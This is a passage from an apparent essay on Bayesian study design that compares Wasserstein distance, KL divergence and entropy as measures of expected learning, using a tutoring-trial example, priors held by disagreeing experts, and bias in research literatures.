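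Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly along the line, and a result moves the mean from μ0 up to μ1. Only people with thresholds between the two means change their decisions, and each gains the distance from their threshold to μ1. These gains, plotted against the threshold, form a triangle with area (μ1 − μ0)²/2. The average over the possible results is s²/2, which is half the expected fall in variance. A planner who has no idea where the thresholds lie would therefore choose the same design whether the aim is precision or better decisions. Frankel and Kamenica reach a similar result for a single decision, in which someone estimates a quantity and loses the square of the error. The value of news is then exactly the squared shift in the mean.

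Thresholds more than 2s from the prior mean contribute only about 1% of the total, so the planner doesn't need to settle how far the range extends. The planner should still consider where the thresholds cluster. If most school districts face similar prices for tutoring, their thresholds will be close together, and assuming an even spread gives too much credit to a trial that shifts beliefs in some other range.

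Averaging over thresholds doesn't give everything that Mikhaeil and Green want, because the squared W2 distance also counts the change in the standard deviation, (σ0 − σ1)², which adds no value in any of these decisions. It might add value in other kinds of decision, and Frankel and Kamenica prove which measures of a shift in belief match the value of news in some decision. Averaging over thresholds for one effect also doesn't cover a study that turns out to be mainly useful for answering a different question.

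The planner also has to put a price on the average before weighing it against the study's cost. *Value of Information*, an article on research design, suggests that funders can do this directly by stating how much they would pay for a given reduction in variance. For basic research any such price will be partly arbitrary, but a funder who uses expected learning to set a sample size also needs one.

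## Whether every shift in belief counts as learning

Suppose the 50-pupil tutoring trial finds a difference of 0.5, and a year later the researchers withdraw the result because an assistant had altered the test scores. Beliefs about tutoring move from N(0.2, 0.2) to N(0.35, 0.141) and then back to N(0.2, 0.2). Three ways of measuring a change in belief give very different totals for this episode.

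| Measure | Trial published | Trial withdrawn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| W2 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.32 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.38 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| Fall in entropy (nats) | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0 |

Mikhaeil and Green defend totals like the 0.32. In their view, people learn something whenever they revise their beliefs, so if a community's beliefs shift and then return to where they started, both shifts count towards the total. They think Lindley's measure, the fall in entropy, suits an oracle who knows the bias of every study and so gets steadily closer to the truth. Real researchers sometimes discover that a method they trusted was flawed, and since they don't know where the truth lies, they can't tell which shifts bring them closer to it.

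The point about the oracle applies less to Lindley than Mikhaeil and Green suggest. Entropy describes how spread out beliefs are, and anyone can calculate it without knowing the truth. Falls in entropy add up over a series of studies whether the studies lead towards the truth or away from it. A community that became certain of a false claim would score well on both Lindley's measure and W2. The real difference between the two measures is how they treat a loss of certainty, which W2 counts as learning and Lindley's measure subtracts.

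Which treatment is better depends on the purpose of the score. A teacher who missed both the trial and its withdrawal has the same beliefs about tutoring as a teacher who followed both, so 0.32 can't be how much the second teacher now knows about tutoring. But an editor deciding whether to print the withdrawal has to consider what readers would go on believing without it, and there a positive score makes more sense than a negative one. Ginebra also requires the information in an observed result to be zero or more. A negative score would imply that researchers are worse off for finding out that their assumptions were wrong, when the finding may be a valuable warning.

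The better-informed teacher has also learned that the trial's scores were false. The model that Mikhaeil and colleagues use for research literatures can represent this knowledge because it treats each method's bias as a second unknown. A surprising study can then make people less sure of the effect, since it suggests that biases are larger than they had thought. A planner could score beliefs about the effect and the bias together, which would directly credit a study for exposing a flaw. Mikhaeil and colleagues also allow a historian to score old studies using today's beliefs about bias instead of the beliefs held at the time. By today's beliefs, the withdrawn trial would have contributed nothing.

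W2 can also give a misleading result a higher score than an accurate one. If the true effect of tutoring is 0.2, a trial that found 0.5 by chance would score 0.161, while one that found 0.2 would score 0.059. This is a smaller problem for a planned study, because its score is averaged over all the effects and results that the prior allows. Across those effects and results, the 50-pupil trial should halve the average squared distance between the effects people consider possible and the true effect, from 0.08 to 0.04.

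An exceptionally large shift may be a reason to distrust the calculation. If the 50-pupil trial found a difference of 1.0, W2 would be 0.40, three times its expected value of 0.134. Under the prior predictive distribution, results that far from 0.2 have a probability of about 1 in 200. Ginebra lists three explanations for a score much larger than expected: the data may be unusually informative, the statistical model may be wrong, or, most likely in his view, the prior may have been concentrated around the wrong value. The researchers should check the test papers before they report the shift as learning.

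### What a small shift guarantees

Villani's theorem, Mikhaeil and Green's main reason for choosing W2, has a precise statement. Let φ(θ) be the payoff from some action when the effect is θ. Suppose φ is continuous and grows no faster than the square of the effect, meaning that |φ(θ)| ≤ C(1 + |θ − θ₀|²) for some constants C and θ₀. Then for any tolerance ε, however small, there is a distance δ such that

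W2(prior, posterior) ≤ δ implies |E[φ] under the prior − E[φ] under the posterior| ≤ ε.

The δ in the theorem has to depend on the payoff, although Mikhaeil and Green word it as though one δ served every payoff. For any fixed δ, multiplying a payoff by a large enough number would break the guarantee. Steep payoffs need a very small δ. For example, a contract might pay a tutoring company nothing if the effect is below 0.199, £1 million if it is above 0.201, and a proportionate sum in between. If beliefs move from N(0.19, 0.001) to N(0.21, 0.001), W2 is only 0.02, but the expected payment rises from almost nothing to almost £1 million.

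A limit on the payoff's slope gives a more usable guarantee. If the payoff never changes by more than L for each unit of the effect, the expected payoff changes by at most L times W2. For a school district that gains θ − c from buying tutoring, L is 1, so a trial with a W2 of 0.05 changes the district's valuation of tutoring by at most 0.05. The result is also worth at most 0.05 to the district, because in this kind of choice a result's value never exceeds the shift in the mean.

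A funder can therefore confidently reject a study if its W2 is sure to be tiny and the payoffs at stake are not steep. But a large W2 does not guarantee that a study is worth funding. The trial with a result of 0.5 has a W2 of 0.161, but a district whose threshold is 0.1 would have bought tutoring anyway, and one whose threshold is 0.4 still won't buy it.

Mikhaeil and Green say that KL divergence lacks a decision-theoretic foundation as general as this. The contrast is weaker than it looks. Kerrigan and colleagues show that for a normal prior, and for others whose log density curves downwards at least as sharply as some normal's, the expected information gain limits the expected squared shift. With a normal prior the limit is

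E[W2²] ≤ 2σ0² × expected information gain.

For the 50-pupil trial, 0.023 is within the limit of 0.028. A planner who finds that a study will yield almost no information therefore also knows that W2 will be small on average, and gets the same reassurance about decisions. However, a small W2 doesn't imply a small KL divergence. The change that triggered the £1 million payment had a W2 of 0.02 and a KL divergence of 200 nats.

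KL divergence is also directly linked to decisions. For a question with two possible answers, Frankel and Kamenica average the value of news across people who would act at different cutoff probabilities. If each cutoff r has weight 1/(r(1 − r)), this average is the KL divergence. A cutoff of 0.01 then counts about 25 times as much as a cutoff of 0.5, so information gain is a sensible choice when many users of the research need to be nearly certain before they act.

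### Noise should not raise a score

Ginebra requires that if one study's data could be used to simulate another's by adding noise, the first study must score at least as high as the second. Statisticians call the first study more informative. The requirement is hard to reject because someone with the first study's data can do at least as well in every decision that depends on the unknown quantity.

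Expected W2 can violate it. Suppose a well is equally likely to be safe or contaminated, coded as 0 and 1. A laboratory test gives the right answer half the time and comes back blank the other half. A clerk replaces each blank with a coin toss and reports only "safe" or "contaminated". The laboratory's results move the probability of contamination to 0 or 1, or leave it at 0.5. The clerk's reports are right three times in four, so they always move it to 0.25 or 0.75.

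Changing the probability of contamination from 0.5 to p requires moving |p − 0.5| of the total probability a distance of 1, so W2² is |p − 0.5| and W2 is its square root.

| Expected score | Laboratory results | Clerk's reports |
|---|---|---|
| W2 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Squared W2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Squared shift in the mean | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Information gain (nats) | 0.35 | 0.13 |

A planner who maximized expected W2 would prefer the clerk's reports to the results the clerk worked from. Under expected squared W2, the two tie. A tie meets Ginebra's requirement, which is only that the better study not score lower, but it gives the planner no reason to choose the original results over the reports.

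The reason is that the clerk's posteriors are averages of the laboratory's. The word "contaminated" covers the true positives and half of the blanks, in equal numbers, so the posterior of 0.75 is the average of 1 and 0.5. Adding noise always averages posteriors in this way. A convex function's value at an average is never more than the average of its values, so noise can't raise the expected value of any convex function of the posterior. Ginebra sets out the full theorem, due mainly to Blackwell, Sherman and Stein: one study is more informative than another exactly when every convex function of the posterior has at least as high an expected value under the first.

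Squared W2 is convex in the posterior, and Helin and colleagues used this to prove their guarantee for quantities with finitely many values. They leave the proof for continuous quantities to others, although the averaging argument doesn't seem to depend on the number of values. Taking the square root removes the convexity, because it scores several moderate shifts higher than one large shift and several outcomes with no shift.

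In the tutoring trial this makes no difference, since both averages rise with the number of pupils. It does matter for studies that usually find nothing but occasionally settle the question, such as a search for a rare particle. Mikhaeil and Green's procedure undervalues these studies, compared with ones that reliably shift everybody's beliefs a little, because it averages the plain distance. A planner can avoid this problem by squaring each distance before averaging.

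### Results in instalments

Researchers who recruit 200 pupils per arm can report their results once, or they can report after every 50 pupils per arm. Readers of the four reports end up with the same data as readers of the single one. The expected totals for the tutoring trial are these:

| Expected total | One report | Four reports |
|---|---|---|
| W2 | 0.192 | 0.296 |
| Squared W2 | 0.044 | 0.036 |
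| Squared shift in the mean | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Information gain (nats) | 0.805 | 0.805 |

A funder who rewarded researchers by W2 would encourage them to split one trial into many papers, while rewards based on squared W2 would encourage them to hold results back. Frankel and Kamenica call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision. They show that valid measures are the only payment schemes that never give anyone a reason to delay disclosure.

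They also prove that a measure is valid exactly when it has three properties. News must never score below zero, news that leaves beliefs unchanged must score zero, and the order in which someone receives two pieces of news must not affect the expected total. It follows that no metric on beliefs is valid. A metric is a distance that is the same in both directions, is zero only between identical points, and never makes a detour shorter than the direct route. The result therefore rules out W2, which is a metric, but not KL divergence, which isn't.

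Metrics conflict with the order condition. Suppose someone reads report A and then a volume that contains both A and B. If they read the volume first, A would add nothing. So if order doesn't matter, reading A and then B must give the same expected total shift in beliefs as reading them together. Under a metric, the two averages can agree only if, for every pair of results, the shift after A plus the shift after B equals the direct shift from the starting belief to the final one.

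Two results can each shift beliefs but cancel out when seen together. For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and the two biases are equally likely. A head raises the probability of the 60% bias from 0.5 to 0.6, and a tail then returns it to 0.5. Someone who saw both tosses at once would not change their beliefs. If the two biases are labelled 0 and 1, the expected total W2 for two tosses is 0.63 when people see them one at a time and 0.23 when they see them together.

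Frankel and Kamenica's theorem concerns unknowns with finitely many values, and it doesn't cover squared W2, which is not a metric because squaring can make a detour shorter. Squared W2 fails the order condition anyway. Start from a normal prior with variance 1, and plan a small study with precision 1 and a large one with precision 8. By the formula 2σ0(σ0 − σ1), the expected scores are:

- small study first: 0.59 for the small study and 0.55 for the large one, 1.14 in all;
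- large study first: 1.33 for the large study and 0.01 for the small one, 1.34 in all.

The expected information gain is 1.15 nats in either order.

The discrepancy comes entirely from the change in the standard deviation. The expected squared shift in the mean totals 0.90 in both orders, because it equals the fall in variance. The squared changes in the standard deviation total 0.24 if the small study comes first and 0.44 if the large one does. The squared shift in the mean would therefore be a valid measure on its own. Mikhaeil and Green would not accept it as a score for finished studies, because a study that confirms the prior mean and makes everyone much surer of it would score zero. They accept inconsistency between orders so that such a study counts.

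This is acceptable for a planner choosing one study to run next, since every candidate starts from the same prior. It matters more to a funder planning a programme of studies or dividing a prize among teams that worked on one question.

Even a valid measure makes only the *expected* total independent of the order in which results arrive. Frankel and Kamenica note that if a measure had the other two properties and was also independent of order for every actual sequence of results, it would have to be zero everywhere. KL divergence assigns 0.02 nats to the head and 0.02 to the tail, though together they left beliefs unchanged. So Mikhaeil and Green are right that the credit for a finished study depends on what came before it, provided that credit is never negative. Lindley's measure, the fall in entropy, avoids this dependence only by allowing negative scores.

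### Shifts towards the edge of a prior

The engineers Huchen Yang, Xinghao Dong and Jin-Long Wu describe in *Bayesian Experimental Design for Model Discrepancy Calibration* how W2 can score a vague answer higher than an exact one. Suppose someone thinks a quantity is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. If they learn that it is exactly 0, W2 is 0.58. If they learn only that it is either 0.5 or 0.7, with equal probability, W2 is 0.78, because a lot of probability has to move from the far side of the range. Yang and colleagues call the excess a "false reward". KL divergence avoids this under a uniform prior, because two posteriors of the same shape then score the same wherever they lie.

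Mikhaeil and Green could reply that the vague answer changed the person's best guess from 0 to 0.6, while the exact answer left it unchanged. Someone about to act on the guess of 0 may well find the vague answer more useful. The objection is also weaker for a planned study, because the planner chooses a design rather than a result. The average posterior equals the prior under any design, so no study can be expected to push beliefs towards one particular edge.

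Yang and colleagues tested how much the effect matters in simulations of a pollutant spreading from a hidden source. The planner started with a uniform prior over the source's position in a square and took six measurements, choosing each sensor's position based on the earlier readings. When its model of the pollutant was right, the planner placed the first sensor slightly nearer the edge with the Wasserstein criteria than with expected information gain, and it needed one more measurement to reach the same precision.

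The gap was wider when the planner scored each sensor position by the data it would actually produce. That version shows the false reward most clearly, but it is less relevant to planning because nobody has the data in advance.

The ranking reversed when the model was wrong. Yang and colleagues started the planner with a source strength of 3 when the true strength was 2, and let later measurements correct the error. Choosing sensor positions by information gain soon concentrated the planner's beliefs on the wrong places. Those beliefs covered the true position only by the fourth stage, compared with the third under the Wasserstein criteria, and the estimate of the strength also improved more slowly.

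According to Yang and colleagues, the Wasserstein designs did better here because they left beliefs more diffuse and so easier to correct. That diffuseness had made the same designs slower when the model was right. A planner who doubts the model could get similar caution more directly by giving the data less weight in Bayes' rule, which Yang and colleagues mention but did not test. They also found a few source positions for which information gain did better even with the wrong model. These simulations are decent evidence for being cautious when the model is in doubt, but weaker evidence for defining learning as distance.

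### When the choice of units helps

W2's dependence on units can help or mislead a planner. Suppose a company isn't sure whether its vans do 10 or 20 miles per gallon, or whether its cars do 30 or 50, and considers the two possibilities equally likely in each case. It can afford a study that will settle one of these questions.

| Score | Van study | Car study |
|---|---|---|
| Squared W2, in miles per gallon | 50 | 200 |
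| Squared W2, in gallons per 100 miles | 12.5 | 0.9 |
| Information gain (nats) | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the vans and cars cover the same distance, the fuel bill depends on gallons per 100 miles, so the company should study the vans. Information gain can't reflect this preference, and W2 ranks the studies wrongly if the company records miles per gallon. Dependence on units is therefore useful when the planner knows which unit reflects how much an error matters. When the unit is only a convention, the ranking of studies may be arbitrary. Ginebra similarly leaves invariance to units off his list of requirements because it loses its appeal when a quantity has a definite physical meaning.

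Units also affect how a planner trades one unknown against another. Suppose a study concerns two effects measured in the same unit, each with a prior standard deviation of 1. One design would reduce the standard deviation of one effect to 0.001 and leave the other at 1. Another would reduce both to 0.1. Expected information gain is higher for the first design (6.9 nats against 4.6), while expected squared W2 is higher for the second (3.6 against 2.0). The second design is clearly better for someone who needs reasonable estimates of both effects. Helin and colleagues have the same worry about imaging, where maximizing information could in an extreme case reconstruct one pixel perfectly and leave the rest of the picture uncertain.

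Kerrigan and colleagues argue from examples like these that a criterion should reflect the errors people care about. For example, an investor usually cares about the variance of future returns, not their entropy. They compared information gain with a distance-based criterion on two standard test problems. The results bear only indirectly on expected learning, because their criterion counts distances between possible data as well as between possible values of the unknowns, and includes the expected distance from prior to posterior only as a limiting case.

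In one problem, Kerrigan and colleagues had each of 50 simulated shoppers make ten comparisons between baskets of three goods, and used the answers to estimate the shopper's preferences. One of the unknowns, ρ, determines how readily the shopper will substitute one good for another. The typical error in ρ was 0.018 for the distance-based designs, 0.047 for designs that maximized an estimate of information gain, and 0.251 for random designs.

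Economists often want the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ itself. The error in the elasticity was 24.9 for the information-based designs and 1.8 for the distance-based ones. The distance-based error fell to 0.5 when Kerrigan and colleagues measured distances in the elasticity (and similarly converted the other unknowns). The same change of variables can't affect which design maximizes information.

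The comparison somewhat favours distance, because Kerrigan and colleagues judged the designs by squared error, which is itself a distance. The figure of 24.9 has a standard error of 15.7, which they attribute to occasional poor designs that failed to rule out values of ρ near 1. Since many pairs of baskets produce almost no information in this problem, part of the gap may come from the search getting stuck rather than from the criterion itself.

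The other problem was to find two hidden sources using 25 sensor readings. Distance-based designs had smaller errors for most of the run, but by the end the two methods had about the same error. A simpler version with one source on a line shows why they choose different positions. Information gain puts the sensor at the centre of the prior, where a reading shows how far away the source is but not whether it lies to the left or the right. This leaves two narrow peaks of probability. The distance-based criterion puts the sensor off to one side because a distance, unlike entropy, depends on how far apart the peaks are.

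Kerrigan and colleagues also gave extra weight to distances when a source lay inside a critical region. The resulting designs showed much sooner whether the region contained a source and located the sources about as accurately as before. A safety inspector might well want this weighting.

Units are most awkward when a funder compares studies of different subjects, such as one on test scores and one on voter turnout. Mikhaeil and Green suggest dividing W2 by the prior standard deviation, so that a score of 1 means a study has removed all uncertainty without moving the mean. In the normal model with a single prior, the expected square of the rescaled score is

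2(1 − σ1/σ0) = 2(1 − e^(−I)),

where I is the expected information gain in nats. The rescaled score therefore ranks studies exactly as information gain does, and it gives up the advantage of measuring learning in units that matter to someone. Mikhaeil and Green recommend comparing studies within a subject, where inputs and outcomes share a scale, and they acknowledge that their score is blind to the importance of the question. To choose between test scores and turnout, the funder has to decide how much a change in each is worth.

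## Whose beliefs forecast the data, and what if they are wrong

When everyone shares a prior and forecasts the data from it, nobody can expect the study to move the average belief in a particular direction. But researchers often propose a study because they think their colleagues are wrong. Mikhaeil and Green want expected learning to reflect the value of such studies, so they separate the beliefs used to forecast the data from the beliefs the study should change.

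### Consensus, pioneer and funder

The consensus prior describes what the relevant researchers can agree on. The pioneer prior belongs to an expert who has theoretical or methodological reasons to think that past studies were biased. She may learn little from a result she saw coming, but her colleagues may learn a lot, and the score is meant to measure their learning. The decision-maker prior belongs to a funder who listens to both sides and gives the pioneer a weight w between 0 and 1:

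funder's prior = w × pioneer prior + (1 − w) × consensus prior.

In Mikhaeil and Green's example, earlier studies have given the field a prior of N(3, 1) for the effect, so nearly everyone believes it is positive. The expert suspects that those studies were biased and that there may be no effect, and her prior is N(0, 3). Suppose she proposes a study whose estimate will have a standard error of 1.

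If the community updates its own prior, the new estimate and the prior have equal precision. The community's mean moves halfway from 3 to the estimate, and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.71 whatever the study finds. The two sides disagree only about the estimate, which the community expects to follow N(3, 1.41) and the pioneer N(0, 3.16). The average squared W2 distance between the community's prior and posterior is then

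- 0.50 + 0.09 = 0.59 if the consensus forecasts the data;
- 2.25 + 2.50 + 0.09 = 4.84 if the pioneer does.

The 0.09 comes from the fall in the standard deviation. The pioneer expects the community's mean to fall by 1.5, which contributes 2.25 when squared, and her uncertainty about the estimate contributes the 2.50. Taking square roots gives a root-mean-square shift of 0.77 under the consensus forecast and 2.20 under hers.

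A funder who forecasts with the mixture expects a squared shift of 0.59 + 4.25w. When w is one third, this is 2.0, the same as a firm believer in the consensus would expect from a study of unlimited size. The funder's opinion of the pioneer can therefore matter more than the size of her study. If the pioneer is wrong and the effect is really 3, the root-mean-square shift will be 0.58, about a quarter of what she forecast.

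### When an empty study scores well

If the pioneer expects her critique of the method to persuade a substantial part of the community, Mikhaeil and Green let her update her own prior and use the result to predict what the community will come to believe. Similarly, they tell the funder to update the mixture, because w already reflects how persuasive the critique is. In both cases they still measure the distance from the consensus prior.

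The two distributions being compared now differ before anyone collects data, which creates a problem. The distance from N(3, 1) to N(0, 3) is √(3² + 2²) = 3.61. The table gives the root-mean-square shift from the consensus prior for studies of several sizes.

| Study | Consensus forecasts, consensus prior updated | Pioneer forecasts, consensus prior updated | Pioneer forecasts, pioneer prior updated |
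|---|---|---|---|
| No data | 0 | 0 | 3.61 |
| Pilot with standard error 3 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 3.84 |
| Standard error 1 | 0.77 | 2.20 | 4.14 |
| Unlimited size | 1.41 | 4.36 | 4.36 |

In the last column, the study with standard error 1 scores 4.14, but about three quarters of the squared score would be present without the study. The funder's mixture has the same defect. With w = ½, the mixture has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2.69, so it is at least 2.26 from the consensus prior before the study begins.

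Mikhaeil and Green conclude that when the pioneer gets a lot of weight, we can expect to learn a lot even from a modest pilot. But the pilot in the table, which has a ninth of the sample, would shift the community by only 0.52 if the community updated its own prior. Nearly all of the 3.84 in the last column is disagreement that the pilot does not resolve.

The simplest remedy is to subtract the no-data score. It works best with squared distances, where the result has a short formula. Write σc and σp for the standard deviations of the consensus and pioneer priors, and σ1 for that of the pioneer's posterior. The expected squared distance minus the squared distance with no data is

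2σc(σp − σ1).

For the study with standard error 1, the difference is 17.10 − 13 = 4.10, and its square root is 2.03. For the pilot, the square root is 1.33. The difference can't be negative when the pioneer both forecasts the data and updates on them, because squared W2 is convex in the posterior and her posteriors average to her prior.

However, the formula no longer depends on the prior means. An expert who agreed with the consensus mean and held the prior N(3, 3) would get the same 4.10 as the pioneer. Subtraction therefore removes the credit for correcting the field's best guess, and that credit was the reason for introducing a pioneer prior.

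A better remedy starts from what the community would believe without the study. If the critique alone would persuade people, the community will move to N(0, 3) anyway. The 3.61 is then due to the critique, and the study should be scored from N(0, 3), which gives 3.51. If people would ignore the critique whatever the data showed, the study should be scored by updating N(3, 1), which gives 2.20.

The remaining possibility is that people will accept the critique only if the data support it. Under Bayes' rule, this can happen only if they already give the critique some weight, so N(3, 1) does not describe their beliefs. Their prior is itself a mixture, and the data change its weights. If the weights start out even, an estimate of 0 raises the pioneer's weight to 0.81, and an estimate of 3 lowers it to 0.22. Scoring a study by comparing the community's mixture before and after the data gives an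 uninformative study zero and still gives credit for persuading sceptics.

### Planning for someone else's analysis

Statisticians separated the planner's beliefs from the analyst's long before work on expected learning. De Santis and Gubbiotti, in *A decision-theoretic approach to sample size determination under several priors*, trace the use of separate design and analysis priors to a 1972 paper by Tsutakawa. The usual example is a company that believes in its drug and must convince a sceptical regulator. Tarek describes a teacher who designs an experiment for a student to learn from, and credits Etzioni and Kadane (1993) with the phrase "designing an experiment for another's analysis".

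*Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for SMART Studies* (2021) shows that the chance of a convincing posterior reduces to ordinary power when the design prior narrows to a single effect and the analysis prior becomes flat. According to *Bayesian sample size determination for multi-site replication studies* (2023), the design prior should represent either the effect size the researcher expects or a target size "deemed interesting to detect". Expected learning should be calculated from the expected size, because a forecast based on a target size doesn't indicate which data are likely.

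De Santis and Gubbiotti use three priors, one each for the planner, the company and the regulator. The company has to live with the regulator's estimate and judges it by squared error. The loss it expects after seeing the data is

the variance of the company's posterior + (company's posterior mean − regulator's posterior mean)².

The planner averages this over the data that the design prior predicts, and chooses the smallest sample that brings the average below a limit. As the sample size n grows, the disagreement term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n² and the variance in proportion to 1/n, so disagreement matters most in small studies.

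In one of their examples, the outcome has a standard deviation of 1 and the regulator uses the plain average of the data. The company's prior has a mean of 0.1 and carries as much weight as 20 patients. The trial needs 25 patients if the planner also expects an effect of 0.1, 39 if the planner expects 0.5, and 77 if the planner expects 1. The number rises because the company's prior would pull its estimate further below the regulator's, and it would take more data to bring the two together.

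The same idea also lets the pioneer score her study by how much she expects it to reduce the squared error in the community's best guess. Before the study that guess is 3, and her expected squared error is 3² + 3² = 18. After a study with standard error 1, the expected squared error is 4.75, of which 0.90 is her own remaining uncertainty and 3.85 is disagreement. The study therefore scores 13.25, while the pilot scores 3.33 and an empty study scores 0.

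Unlike W2, this score counts only movement towards what the forecaster expects to be true. Mikhaeil and Green already rely on the pioneer's opinion about where the truth lies when they use her prior to forecast the data, though they would probably object to this score because nobody knows where the truth lies. A funder who doesn't want to rely on her opinion alone can average her score with the consensus's score of 0.5.

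A planner can also aim directly at agreement. In *Towards agreement*, Burt considers an experimenter whose data will be read by people with different priors. The experimenter chooses a design that has a high enough probability, under the experimenter's own prior, of leading all of them to the correct decision. In the tutoring trial, a sceptic with the prior N(0, 0.2) and an enthusiast with N(0.2, 0.2) have prior means 0.2 apart. Their posterior means will be 0.1 apart after a trial with 50 pupils per arm and 0.04 apart after one with 200, whatever the trials find.

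### Bias that more pupils cannot remove

The pioneer's complaint was that earlier studies were biased. The model that Mikhaeil and colleagues use to trace research literatures can express this complaint directly, without a separate prior for each camp. In its basic form, study t reports

estimate = true effect + bias of study t + sampling error,

where the bias has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The bias may come from a flaw in the method, or from a gap between what the study measures and what people want to know. Rats differ from humans, and the schools that volunteer for a tutoring trial may differ from the rest of the district.

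Recruiting more people reduces sampling error but not bias. In the tutoring trial, the estimate has variance 2/n + τ². If τ is 0.1, the variance can't fall below 0.01, which is the variance of an unbiased trial with 200 pupils per arm. The next table shows how this affects the root-mean-square shift for the prior N(0.2, 0.2).

| Pupils per arm | Unbiased trial of equal precision | Shift without bias | Shift with bias |
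|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 0.153 | 0.143 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.210 | 0.184 |
| 1,000 | 167 | 0.250 | 0.204 |
| Unlimited | 200 | 0.283 | 0.210 |

Increasing the sample from 200 to 1,000 pupils per arm adds 0.040 to the expected shift without bias but only 0.020 with it. A planner who ignores bias will therefore pay for extra pupils who add little. *Learning What to Learn* (2025) similarly separates sampling error from bias in designs that combine experiments with observational studies. It assumes only that the observational bias is below some limit, and it bounds the expected squared error by a sampling term plus a term that depends on that limit.

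Splitting the sample across several trials helps if each trial has its own independent bias. A single trial of 200 pupils per arm is only as precise as an unbiased trial of 100 per arm, but four trials of 50 per arm in different districts are together as precise as an unbiased trial of 160 per arm. Splitting doesn't help if the bias comes from a method that all four trials share.

Mikhaeil and colleagues represent shared bias by adding a separate bias for each method, as in their study of the minimum wage. They call the resulting series of W2 scores, one for each study as it appeared, a sequential meta-analysis research trace.

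They tried the trace on Many Labs, a project in which psychology laboratories repeated the same experiments. In the experiment they chose, some participants spent a minute imagining a meeting with a Muslim stranger and others imagined a walk outdoors (the laboratory in Turkey used a Christian stranger). All then rated their interest in learning about Islam and meeting Muslims from 1 to 9. Results from the first few laboratories shifted beliefs considerably, and later results hardly shifted them. This is a reasonable check on the trace, because researchers expect diminishing returns from repeating nearly identical experiments.

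A better method can shift beliefs even when more data from the old one would not. Suppose that an enormous tutoring trial with a biased method has left beliefs with a standard deviation of 0.089, and that testing another thousand pupils the same way would add nothing. A new, unbiased trial with 50 pupils per arm would have an expected root-mean-square shift of 0.037, which is small but needs only a hundred pupils.

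Mikhaeil and colleagues simulated a more abrupt change, in which ten studies used a flawed method and an eleventh introduced an accurate one. The eleventh study was about as precise as the others, so ordinary meta-analysis gave it no special weight, but it stood out in the trace. In one version, the community had always suspected the old method. In another, it had trusted the old method until theoretical work cast doubt on it, and the community's uncertainty rose when the eleventh study appeared. The more the community came to doubt the old method, the more influential the eleventh study was.

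The second version brings back the no-data problem, because the trace includes doubts that the theoretical work created in the eleventh study's credit. The bias model can separate the two contributions. In the example with the consensus N(3, 1), suppose everyone accepts from the critique that past studies shared a bias with a standard deviation of 3, as likely to be upward as downward. Beliefs widen to N(3, 3.16), a W2 distance of 2.16, before anyone recruits a participant. A study with standard error 1 and no such bias then has an expected root-mean-square shift of 3.74, compared with 0.77 before the critique. Members of the consensus can make both calculations, so the funder doesn't need to guess how much weight the pioneer deserves.

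The minimum-wage trace depends on a similar widening. Research up to the early 1980s suggested that a 10% rise in the minimum wage reduced employment by 1% to 3%, with the smaller figure more likely. Mikhaeil and colleagues summarize this research as an N(−0.15, 0.07) prior for the elasticity. They then widen it to N(−0.15, 0.31), "somewhat arbitrarily" in their words, because many labour economists distrusted that evidence by the late 1980s. Even a perfect study has an expected root-mean-square shift of only 0.10 under the narrow prior, compared with 0.44 under the wide one. Mikhaeil and colleagues say the story does not depend on the exact numbers, but Card and Krueger's study could hardly have stood out as it does if economists had still trusted the earlier results.

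These beliefs about bias have to come from outside the data. If every tutoring trial overstated the effect by 0.1, the results would look exactly like those of unbiased trials of a programme whose true effect was 0.1 larger. Mikhaeil and colleagues conclude that a fully agnostic meta-analysis is impossible, and recommend checking how the conclusions change with the assumptions. A planner can likewise calculate expected learning for several values of τ. In the tutoring trial, the first few dozen pupils add almost as much expected learning with bias as without it, so choosing a small trial is safer than choosing a very large one.

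### How well experts forecast results

The consensus prior is only as good as the people or studies it comes from, and social science now has a fair amount of evidence about its forecasters. The Sloan Foundation (2019) funded an online platform that collects forecasts of experiments before the results are known, on the grounds that new knowledge is hard to measure without a record of what scholars expected. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024, which had attracted 53,298 forecasts. Of the 100 projects, 66 had results.

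On average, forecasters overestimated treatment effects, but the average forecast still predicted well which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, though expertise in the study's field did not help. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

Earlier work on credentials found similar results. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, found that experts as a group forecast better than non-experts, except when ranking the treatments from best to worst. Citations, academic rank and field did not improve accuracy. Confidence predicted accuracy to some extent, especially among non-experts. Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, still found a large gap between experts and the public when they asked 127 professional economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results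 of an experiment on education policy. The households were far less accurate about both average outcomes and treatment effects.

These findings support using the average forecast of a broad group of researchers, shrunk towards zero, as the centre of a consensus prior. They give less support to the pioneer, and little to a funder who raises w because the applicant is eminent or works in exactly the right field. The studies' findings on confidence are contradictory. A record of accurate forecasts would be a better reason to raise w, since DellaVigna and Vivalt found that some people consistently forecast better than others across studies.

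The evidence for medicine is less direct. Van Zwet and colleagues' median power of 13% suggests that trialists also expect too much. If a trial was planned for 80% power but had 13%, the true effect was about 30% of the planned effect. But trialists often choose the planned effect because it would matter to patients or because it fits the budget, so it's a poor guide to what they believed.

### How errors in the prior change the plan

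Optimism affects different planning rules in different ways. Suppose tutoring's true effect is 0.2 and the researchers plan for 0.3. The power formula then gives 175 pupils per arm instead of the 393 needed for 80% power, and the trial's actual power is 46%.

Expected learning doesn't depend on the mean of a shared prior, so the same optimism leaves the score unchanged. Actual learning will be somewhat greater than forecast, because the results will tend to correct the mistake. If the effects of programmes like this one follow N(0.1, 0.2), the 50-pupil trial will shift the beliefs of people who start from N(0.2, 0.2) by a root-mean-square of 0.161, compared with the 0.153 they forecast.

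The width of the prior matters much more. For a root-mean-square shift of 0.15, the funder needs 47 pupils per arm under the prior N(0.2, 0.2) but only 2 under N(0.2, 0.4). Pawel and Held also find a strong dependence on the prior's width in planning by Bayes factors. When the design and analysis priors are the same and centred on no effect, doubling their standard deviation cuts the required sample to a quarter.

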